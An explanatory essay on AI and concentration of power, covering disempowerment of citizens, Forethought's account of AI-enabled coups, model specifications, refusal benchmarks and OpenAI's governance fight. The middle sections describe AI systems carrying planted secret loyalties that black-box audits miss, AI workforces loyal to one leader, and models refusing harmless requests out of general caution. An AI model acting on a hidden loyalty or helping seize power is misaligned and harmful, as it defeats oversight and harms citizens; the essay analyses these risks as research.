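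Citizens without leverage are not always poor. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, early childhood deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers decide how generous to be by judging what threatens their hold on power. Omanis got far better clinics, but they could not have voted the sultan out if he had closed them.

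Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a broader process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people keep economies and governments roughly in line with their wishes in two ways. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without intending to, because firms and states need human workers and so have to keep them alive, educated and reasonably content. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, because a strike achieves little if machines can do the work, and people who earn less have less say over what companies make.

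Nobody would have to plan this. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Firms that profit from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising that make further automation easier. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable, perhaps on public payments, but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

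The two works differ on who would end up with power. Drago and Laine mostly expect it to go to the people who own or control AI, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think it could also pass to the AI systems themselves, if those systems act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise.

Both accounts depend on AI improving until it can replace people in nearly every job. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalls while many jobs still require people to work alongside machines, those workers keep some leverage.

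### What a tax strike costs

A simple budget shows how far leverage could fall. Suppose a state collects 100 a year in revenue. In the first case, 80 comes from taxes on wages. In the second, AI companies and other owners of capital pay most of the taxes, and only 10 comes from wages. In both cases, some wage-earners then refuse to pay their taxes for a year.

| Share of wage tax withheld | Loss when wages supply 80 | Loss when wages supply 10 |
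|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 1 |
| 50% | 40 | 5 |
| 100% | 80 | 10 |

Suppose giving the strikers what they want would cost the government 8. Holding out costs it just as much once the strikers withhold a large enough share of the wage tax. That share is the cost of the concession divided by the revenue from the wage tax, which comes to 10% in the first state and 80% in the second. If the concession would cost 12, even a complete tax strike in the second state would cost the government less than conceding.

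Each striker risks the same fine or prison sentence in both states, but in the second, each person has to believe that far more people will join. This makes the coordination problem in Weingast's model much harder.

Most employees can't withhold income tax, because their employer deducts it before paying them. They would have to strike, and the first state would then lose their output as well as their taxes. The second state would lose less output, because machines keep most of its economy running.

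Citizens who pay little tax can still have leverage if the state depends on their work. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers nearly stopped the country's oil exports, and the Shah fled a few weeks later. These workers were a small part of the population and contributed little of the state's revenue in tax, but its oil revenue depended on their work. In an automated economy, technicians at power stations and data centres might have similar leverage until machines could do their jobs too.

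### Votes, courts and a share of the income

The comparison with oil is weakest where citizens already have political rights. Most of the rulers in the oil studies did not face competitive elections before the oil money arrived. But a democracy that automated its economy would start with parties, courts and voters who expect the government to obey them. Votes can protect a group whose work the state no longer needs. Retired people, for example, pay little tax on wages and rarely strike, yet politicians in most democracies avoid cutting their pensions.

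But pensioners live among people who still work and who expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has yet had a population in which hardly anyone's work mattered to the government. Venezuela is a warning against relying on elections alone. It was among the 15 most oil-reliant countries on Ross's list and had held competitive elections since 1958. After Hugo Chávez took office in 1999, he and his successor dismantled most of the checks on the presidency. Oil was only one of many causes, and one country doesn't disprove the average pattern among democracies.

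A government could also tax AI profits and share the money, as Norway saves its oil income for all its citizens. Drago and Laine doubt this would happen by default, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind one that didn't. A state that took most of the profits would also gain the kind of income that seems to have protected dictators from their citizens after the 1970s. Oil had no clear effect on whether dictatorships survived when foreign companies kept most of the profits, but it seems to have helped them survive after governments took the money. But if AI companies keep their profits, ministers may come to depend on a few firms. Citizens need some way to control the money in either case.

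The budget example shows why a promise to share might not last. Suppose the second state has promised to pay its citizens 30 of its 100 every year, and a new government wants to keep the money. In the first state, people could respond by withholding half of the wage tax, which would cost the government 40. In the second state, they could withhold at most 10, so the government would still gain 20 by breaking the promise.

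Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depended on the budget process, like other spending. Alaskans could still vote, and the size of the dividend became a major issue in the next election for governor. The election was a useful remedy because officials would carry out the result.

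Courts and elections depend on people who enforce judgments, count ballots and refuse orders from a leader who has lost. If AI systems did these jobs, the protection would depend on whose instructions the systems followed, even if nobody had set out to seize power. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes bringing institutions closer to ordinary people as AI grows more powerful. Its co-author Luke Drago may have a business interest in how people respond to the warning, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, a company whose privacy-preserving approach to AI he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

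Norway's experience is a reason to settle the rules for AI income early, while governments still need workers and taxpayers. But a later majority can rewrite those rules, as Fidesz did with Hungary's constitution. Citizens would need to keep some way to block a rewrite, such as a required referendum and officials who would refuse to apply new rules without one.

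## AI-enabled coups: Forethought's analysis and the rules it proposes

Officials who might refuse to apply unlawful rules protect citizens only as long as the government needs officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove that need. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power over a country, including an established democracy.

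The argument is based on hypothetical scenarios. Nobody has staged a coup in this way, and the automated armies and ministries in the scenarios do not exist. The argument's strength depends on how well it fits past coups and how likely its assumptions about future AI are to be true.

### Why a coup takes many people

Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup in the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government suddenly. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on his power one after another, as happened in Venezuela.

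Both kinds of coup need many people to cooperate. Davidson follows Singh's account of military coups, in which plotters have to convince the rest of the army that they have already won. They then have to run the country, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because of widespread discontent. A president attempting an executive coup needs officials and supporters, and has to give them reasons they can accept, which limits how openly he can grab power.

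Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 but notes that they are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Such loyalty hindered Yoon when he declared martial law in Seoul.

Davidson adds a third kind of coup, in which the leaders of an AI company seize power. He calls this more speculative because history offers few parallels, mostly rich American companies in poor countries. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried it. Arms manufacturers need soldiers to use their weapons, and governments buy from several manufacturers. Neither limit would apply to a company that had no serious rival and supplied both the weapons and the AI that operated them.

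### Three risk factors and what they assume

Nearly all of the argument depends on AI becoming better than the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and able to control robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders considered this plausible within five or ten years.

One risk factor is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader, meaning that their makers have trained them to put that person's orders above everything else. The risk depends on armies and ministries replacing people with AI on a large scale, and on the leader getting to decide whose orders the systems put first. Forethought gives several reasons why he might. A head of state often has a legal claim to command the army, rivalry with another country can speed up the army's automation, and a war or disaster may leave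 little time for careful review. Davidson thinks that robots programmed to follow only the president might be legal in the United States, because the Constitution makes no provision for a robot army. Partial automation could be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

Another is secret loyalty, where an AI system is deliberately built to serve one person or group while appearing to serve the ministry or army that uses it. Forethought considers executives at leading AI companies the likeliest beneficiaries. For this to work, someone would have to build in the loyalty without colleagues noticing, auditors would have to miss it, and governments would then have to use the system widely. In 2025 Forethought thought that building a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it took so much technical work.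 It expects this to become easier if AI systems take over most AI research, since fewer people would then see how a company makes its models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports tests in which auditors who could only question a model from outside rarely found a planted loyalty, while checks of its training data did find it. Detecting a secret loyalty may therefore depend largely on what developers let auditors see.

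The remaining factor is exclusive access, where a few people can use much stronger AI than anyone else. It requires a large and lasting gap between the leading developer and its competitors, or between a developer's executives and everyone else. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and thinks a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead. A government might also merge the leading projects for security reasons. Inside a company, executives could keep the strongest systems for themselves, and they would need fewer of the researchers who might object. A lead of a few months matters more when AI is improving quickly, so this factor depends heavily on the forecast that AI will accelerate AI research.

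Exclusive access could be dangerous even if armies never adopted AI, but Davidson is much less sure that such access alone would be enough for a coup. He expects a leader to use superior AI mainly for advice on getting loyal systems into government, and he thinks those systems, if widely deployed, could be enough without brilliant strategy. The argument therefore depends most on whose orders an automated army would follow.

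### Rules, enforcement and several independent powers

Forethought sorts its safeguards into three classes: rules on how people may use AI, technical measures that enforce those rules, and steps that give several independent actors the power to intervene. The table lists the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Class | Risk factor it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it | Rule | Loyalty to one leader |
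| No single person commands enough military AI for a coup | Rule | Loyalty to one leader |
| Armed forces use AI from several independent developers | Rule | Secret loyalties |
| Outside auditors inspect models, training data and code | Enforcement | Secret loyalties |
| Security measures apply to senior executives too | Enforcement | Secret loyalties and exclusive access |
| Developers share strong capabilities with several independent bodies | Several actors | Exclusive access |
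| Developers disclose what their models can do and who uses them | Several actors | Exclusive access |

Forethought describes two ways to divide command of military AI. Each junior officer could control a small group of machines, so that a general has to work through human subordinates. Or a large group of machines could act only when several people approve the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Suppose an army has 10,000 machines and a coup needs 2,000. If one person commands them all, he can stage the coup alone. If 100 officers command 100 each, a coup leader has to win over 20 of them, and any of the 20 can stall or inform on him. Dividing command would restore some of the need for cooperation that automation removed.

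Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an uprising. It wants such weapons to have a simple off-switch under human control that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement.

An army that buys from several suppliers is still vulnerable if they all design their products with one company's AI, because that company could compromise all of them. Forethought would therefore require different AI developers as well as different manufacturers. Davidson also thinks a coup could succeed with a tenth of the systems if the makers of the other nine-tenths had told them to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Splitting an army's AI among ten suppliers would then limit the damage only if the other nine suppliers' systems would act to protect the lawful government, and they would need some way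 to identify it.

Forethought wants independent audit teams to be able to inspect the model's internals, its training data, the code that produced it and the record of changes to that code. It also proposes having different teams control different stages of development, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that anyone checking the model later could detect tampering. These measures slow work down, and Forethought accepts that companies under pressure will keep them only if the burden is small.

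### What "follow the law" would mean in a crisis

A law-following AI system obeys the law and refuses to help its users break it. This rule is usually clear, but it is harder to apply during a coup, because coups happen when people disagree about what the law is.

South Korea's night of martial law shows how much judgment such a system would need. The Constitutional Court took until the following April to rule that the ban on the Assembly's sessions was unlawful. A robot guarding the gate would have had to reach that conclusion within minutes, while the president insisted the order was valid. The decision would have been much easier after the Assembly voted to end martial law, so clear rules that help citizens and soldiers act together would also help machines.

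Hungary is a harder case because most of what Fidesz did was legal there. It broke European law at times, but it had the votes to change Hungarian law. Law-following AI in the ministries would have carried out most of those changes faster than people did. Forethought's candidate rules partly address this because they also include a rule that government AI should not serve partisan interests. But deciding what counts as partisan would be at least as contentious as deciding what is lawful.

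Someone therefore has to interpret the rules, and Forethought sees a danger in each obvious way of doing so. If AI systems follow what the writers of a rule intended, those writers gain a great deal of power, because their intentions may not be visible in the text. If the systems defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup itself. Soldiers today would ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government, but machines trained to defer to the court would obey it. If each system relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole that no human would accept. Forethought's most confident advice is to test models and rules on an enormous number of difficult cases, including absurd ones, before anyone depends on them. That should reduce failures, but it doesn't settle who decides the right answer in each test.

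### Could a leader simply remove the safeguards?

A person powerful enough to misuse AI may also be able to cancel the audits or rewrite the rules meant to prevent it. Forethought accepts that a leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, and gives three reasons for adopting them anyway.

Some safeguards can't be changed without another party's consent. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone, and officials who share authority over AI would lose power if they gave it up. These safeguards last only while the other party can refuse. A government may be able to pressure a supplier or find a more willing one. One side may also come to hold all the votes it needs, as with Hungary's two-thirds rule. Shared authority restrains a leader if the people who share it owe their positions to someone other than the leader.

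Forethought also thinks that many would-be usurpers are opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but would not work for years to get it. Even a safeguard they could remove could therefore stop them. Suppose, as an invented example, that an official would gain 100 from a successful coup and lose 50 from a failed one. If AI systems loyal to him are already in place and the chance of success is 50%, he gains 25 on average and has reason to try. If he first has to remove the safeguards, and colleagues stop him half the time, his chance of success falls to 25%. He then loses 12.5 on average and has no reason to try.

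The same safeguards would not deter a desperate leader. If he already expects to go to prison, failure might leave him only 5 worse off, and he would still gain about 21 on average. Forethought has no data on how many potential usurpers are opportunists, and such data would be hard to collect because people who never attempt a coup leave no record. Yoon, at least, prepared his attempt with his defence minister and several generals.

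The last reason is that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people should want protection from each other. This is a good argument for acting early, because anyone who learns they are ahead will no longer have this reason to want protection.

### Who gets the strongest models

Giving more people access to powerful AI makes it harder for a small group to overpower everyone else, but it also gives criminals, terrorists and hostile states more chances to get hold of it. Forethought proposes different sharing rules for different capabilities.

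| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First the people who protect critical systems, under close monitoring |
| AI research | Employees of several teams and outside auditors |
| Strategy | The public where possible, otherwise many independent bodies |

Anthropic and OpenAI both put the approach to hacking into practice in 2026. In the spring, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help, was too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to selected companies that run important digital infrastructure, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems first. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first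 model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and gave only a small group of testers the full capabilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026).

Both decisions were sensible protection against misuse, because attackers would otherwise have had the tools before defenders could repair their systems. But they let each company choose which organisations could defend themselves, and its leaders kept control of the unrestricted model. This is still far from the exclusive access that worries Forethought. Two competing companies had strong models within months of each other, and a British government institute tested Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, as The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

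A handful of independent organisations with access may be enough to expose an attempted seizure of power, as a rough calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose each organisation has a 50% chance of noticing and exposing the attempt, and a 1% chance of letting the capability reach criminals. With five organisations, the chance that at least one exposes the attempt is 97%, and the chance of a leak is 5%. With 100, exposure is almost certain, but the chance of a leak is 63%. The results depend on the organisations acting independently. Partners whose access the developer can withdraw at any time may be slow to accuse it, so Forethought's list of trusted bodies includes auditors, legislators from several parties and, for some capabilities, foreign governments.

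### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Forethought recommends putting rules against coups into model specifications, the documents in which developers state how their AI systems should behave. Developers then train the systems to follow these documents. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and published the current approach in January 2026 as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

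*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the central passage. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters and writes that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone gains power by a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. A short list of absolute bans covers the most extreme seizures of power, and Claude has to use its judgement for the rest.

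The constitution's reasoning is close to Forethought's. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's lead authors, and Holden Karnofsky, a contributor, had both commented on Forethought's report.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a narrower scope than the comparison with a soldier suggests. It applies to the general-access models, and the company says that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. These could well include military systems, which matter most in Forethought's scenarios. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse wrongful orders without undermining the people entitled to correct or stop it. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* points out that the text is very unclear about what the model may do when the people giving it orders have no right to.

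OpenAI takes a different approach. Its *Model Spec* (2025) sets out "red-line principles", including a commitment not to let its models erode people's participation in civic life. But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be ruling on morality for everyone. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective.

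Each company has identified a real danger. A usurper could use a model that refuses few orders, but if a model refuses orders on moral grounds, whoever trained its morals gains power. A rule that protects specific procedures, such as elections or the meeting of a parliament, would require the model to use less moral judgement than a general rule about illegitimate power.

Neither document binds its publisher the way a constitution binds a government. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objects that a real constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and that Anthropic's does not set out to do this. Anthropic can also amend the text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early to make amendment difficult, because the document is an early draft on very hard questions. He is probably right, but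 easy amendment leaves these rules among the safeguards that a company's leaders could remove. Publishing the text helps because outsiders can see when it changes, though they can't tell from it how a model behaves.

### Do models refuse to help?

Both companies say that their models may not always behave as intended. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is the best available test of how models respond to requests for help with changing who holds power. The researchers sent such requests to 24 models, half American and half Chinese, in settings from the workplace to government. A few requests might concern a promotion or a licence, while others would affect a whole society. The researchers also sent requests that shift no power but that models often refuse for other reasons.

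| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a society | 41.3% |
| No power changes hands (comparison) | 20.3% |

Models refused to help take power more often than the sum of their refusal rates for its two parts, gaining power and removing someone else's, would predict. That sum is 17.6%, six percentage points below the actual rate. Whatever the cause of this caution, refusals of requests to take power also tripled as the target grew from one person to a society, while refusals in the comparison group showed no such trend.

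Even so, models gave some help with nearly six in ten requests to take power from a society. Average refusal rates for requests that shift power ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% across models, so a person refused by one model can try another. A strict rule at one company protects the public only if the more permissive models are too weak to help much.

The study measures refusals, not compliance with Anthropic's or OpenAI's document. Some of the requests were probably harmless, so refusing them would be a mistake. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and sent each request once, so the models might behave differently in normal use. Models that refused one type of request tended to refuse the others, including the comparison requests, which suggests that part of the pattern is general caution. To find out whether a specification works, researchers would need to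 compare versions of a model trained with and without the passage on power. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* calls for this kind of data. A test in a chat window also doesn't show how a system would behave after months of work inside a ministry, where each task might look like routine administration.

A second test, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), examined whether 17 models would help governments try to influence opinion in other countries. Most would help at least some of the time. All but one of the Chinese models were also 55 to 78 percentage points less willing to help with true claims critical of China than with comparable harmless claims. The researchers found this tilt towards one government, whatever its origin, by comparing matched requests. A secret loyalty that appeared only under conditions known to its owner would be much harder to find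 this way.

### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar has since argued that power could become extremely concentrated without anyone seizing it. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she describes three developments that could reinforce each other. Some people may grab power deliberately. Most people may lose their economic leverage as AI does their work. The public, journalists and courts may find it harder to understand what is happening in time to respond. She says she wouldn't be very concerned about such extreme concentration if AI stopped improving now.

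She illustrates this with an imagined United States in which everyone can still vote. Small groups in each party choose the candidates with the help of AI systems from large technology companies, and the systems favour candidates who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete over who will pay people the most, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile a few people decide the country's foreign policy, its investments and much of what the public hears.

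Most of the safeguards against coups would do little here. Nobody in the story gives the army an unlawful order, and a law-following AI would have few laws to enforce. Many of the steps would involve what look like ordinary requests for help succeeding in business or politics, and models in the PowerBench study almost never refused those. Hadshar favours AI tools that help people understand public events, and she favours giving several branches of government access to the best systems. She thinks the tools could also make it easier for a majority to organise, although plotters could use them too.

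She also warns that some safeguards only move power from one group to another. Government oversight of AI companies makes a corporate coup less likely but gives officials more control that they could abuse. A well-meaning company might hide a way to disable its systems in case a government used them to seize power, and audits for secret loyalties would remove that protection. But a company could get much the same protection openly, through a contract that lets it shut the systems down under stated conditions. The public would then know about this power and could debate whether the company should have it.

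## OpenAI from 2015 to 2026: whether a company's own charter can bind its leaders

If a company can shut down AI systems that a government relies on, outsiders have reason to ask who controls the company's leaders. Shareholders usually do, but their main interest is profit. OpenAI's founders instead gave it a public purpose and a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within five days. Several of the people involved testified at a trial in 2026, so this test of a company's own rules is unusually well documented. The value of such a rule depends on who can use it, who can remove it, and whether it has ever worked against the leadership.

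### A purpose, a charter and a cap on profits

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015), and its funders committed $1 billion. A nonprofit has no owners, so its directors owe their loyalty to its purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI registered, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity.

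In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that came close to building AGI first and help that project instead. But the Charter doesn't define undue concentration, and it gives nobody outside OpenAI the right to decide whether the company has kept its promises.

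Building large models soon took more money than donors would give. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit company that it controlled, with a limit on what investors could earn. OpenAI (2019) set that limit at 100 times the investment for the first round, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

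These rules gave the board strong formal powers. It could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could dismiss the board. But the company increasingly depended on resources the board did not control. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, supplied the computers and held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Employees had shares in future profits, and those shares would be worth little if the business failed.

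### Five days in November 2023

On the morning of Friday 17 November, the board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was chairman and president, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The others, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, did not work for OpenAI. These three needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever gave it. In its announcement that day, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported.

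On Saturday investors and senior employees pressed the board to bring Altman back. Talks continued on Sunday but failed. Murati had taken Altman's side, and the board replaced her that evening with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video platform Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The other directors had met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, according to Sutskever's testimony in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever was not keen on the merger, though OpenAI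 had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing.

*The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear, during his two days as chief executive, threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing. The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new members joined.

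### What the board could not keep

Nobody legally overruled the board. Altman had no right to his job, and Microsoft had no vote. But if the employees had gone to Microsoft, they could have built much the same systems using Microsoft's computers and existing licence, with no Charter or nonprofit above them. The board would have kept a legal entity with hardly any staff. So even a director who cared only about the mission could conclude that giving in would serve it better.

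The employees had solved the coordination problem that Weingast described. They wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, which removed most of the risk of joining a protest that failed. Each new signature also made the threat more believable to those who had not yet signed. They acted together to protect a leader from a rule, the reverse of what people had done in Seoul. They also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valuing the company at about $86 billion was now in doubt. Some of them probably also objected to losing their chief executive without an explanation.

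### Was the board right?

The board's defenders first argue that it needed reliable information to supervise anyone. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that she and her colleagues doubted what Altman told them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also described lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence and wrote a 52-page document for the board. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

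David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. That point is hard to dispute, but his harsher opinions about OpenAI rested on facts that Musk's lawyers, who were paying him $1,500 an hour, had asked him to assume.

The case against the board is mostly about how it acted. After a year of collecting evidence, it showed none to the public or the staff, and Shear had to threaten to resign when he asked to see it. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust rather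 than worries about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But the new board had chosen the firm, and the public never saw the full report.

Given the testimony, it is fairly likely that the board had adequate grounds. If the board had published some of the evidence on Friday, some employees might have hesitated before signing, though they would still have had financial reasons to want Altman back. A rule is also weak if directors can use it only by winning over the staff, the investors and the press in a single weekend.

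Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Rosie Campbell worked on a team that studied how to reduce the risks of AGI, including concentrations of power. She testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. OpenAI dissolved her team later in 2024.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend the proceeds on charity, but it would no longer oversee the business. Its board, which had already lost a fight with the chief executive, would no longer have the authority to challenge him.

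The plan met resistance. Musk was already suing. Former employees and charities objected that OpenAI was depriving the public of control over a valuable technology that the nonprofit held on its behalf. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had asked how the company meant to move assets out of the charity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser.

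On 5 May 2025 OpenAI reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). The company did not admit that its critics were right. Ten days later it wrote to Bonta that many of the legal arguments in a petition against the restructuring would "collapse under a fair account of the facts" (OpenAI, 2025).

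The new plan still abolished the cap on profits. Altman argued that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. To see what the nonprofit gave up, suppose investors put in 10 with a cap of 100 times their investment, so they can receive at most 1,000. The last column uses the 26% stake that the nonprofit eventually received.

| Total paid out to owners | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
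|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 260 |
| 1,351 | 351 | 351 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,600 |

The nonprofit does better with shares than with the cap if profits are moderate, and far worse if they are enormous. The founders had designed the cap for enormous profits, which would also concentrate the most wealth. As a partial substitute, the nonprofit will receive additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number grows with the price. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company.

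### The settlement of October 2025

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general had agreed not to object. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's share has probably shrunk since then. At the trial in May 2026, OpenAI's lawyer valued the stake at $200 billion, about 23% of the company's $852 billion valuation.

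The Foundation alone holds a special class of shares, Class N, that lets it appoint every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and replace them at any time, so control of the company does not depend on these percentages.

The attorneys general also secured terms on safety. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that on safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation. It can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the Group's board meetings but isn't a member.

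Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The boards' membership supports his doubt. When the settlement took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board. One of the seven had to give up the Group seat within a year, which would still leave six of the eight supervising themselves. Directors who serve on both boards receive yearly training on their duty to the mission, and the Group's own compliance officer helps provide it.

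The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares. But under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it must give the state at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the Group or a weakening of those shares. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, though it does not let him veto the decision. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without his consent. A weakness of the memorandum is that it relies on information OpenAI supplied and does not require outside audits of the company's models.

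The agreement also obliges the company to publish the 2018 Charter. Publication alone may not mean much, because OpenAI has often reworded its aims. In nine years of tax filings it changed its mission statement six times, and the 2025 form no longer mentions safety, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that it had changed the wording but not the goal. In the spring of 2026 Altman published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more political and more concerned with the present than the Charter. On its policy page, OpenAI now writes of resisting AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few", which is close to its old promise and just as hard to enforce.

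### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, left its board in 2018, and later founded a competitor, xAI. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. He asked the court to award $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts, and undo the restructuring.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, and again in 2025, without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether there was any part of its mission that the nonprofit could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that it could have had more money.

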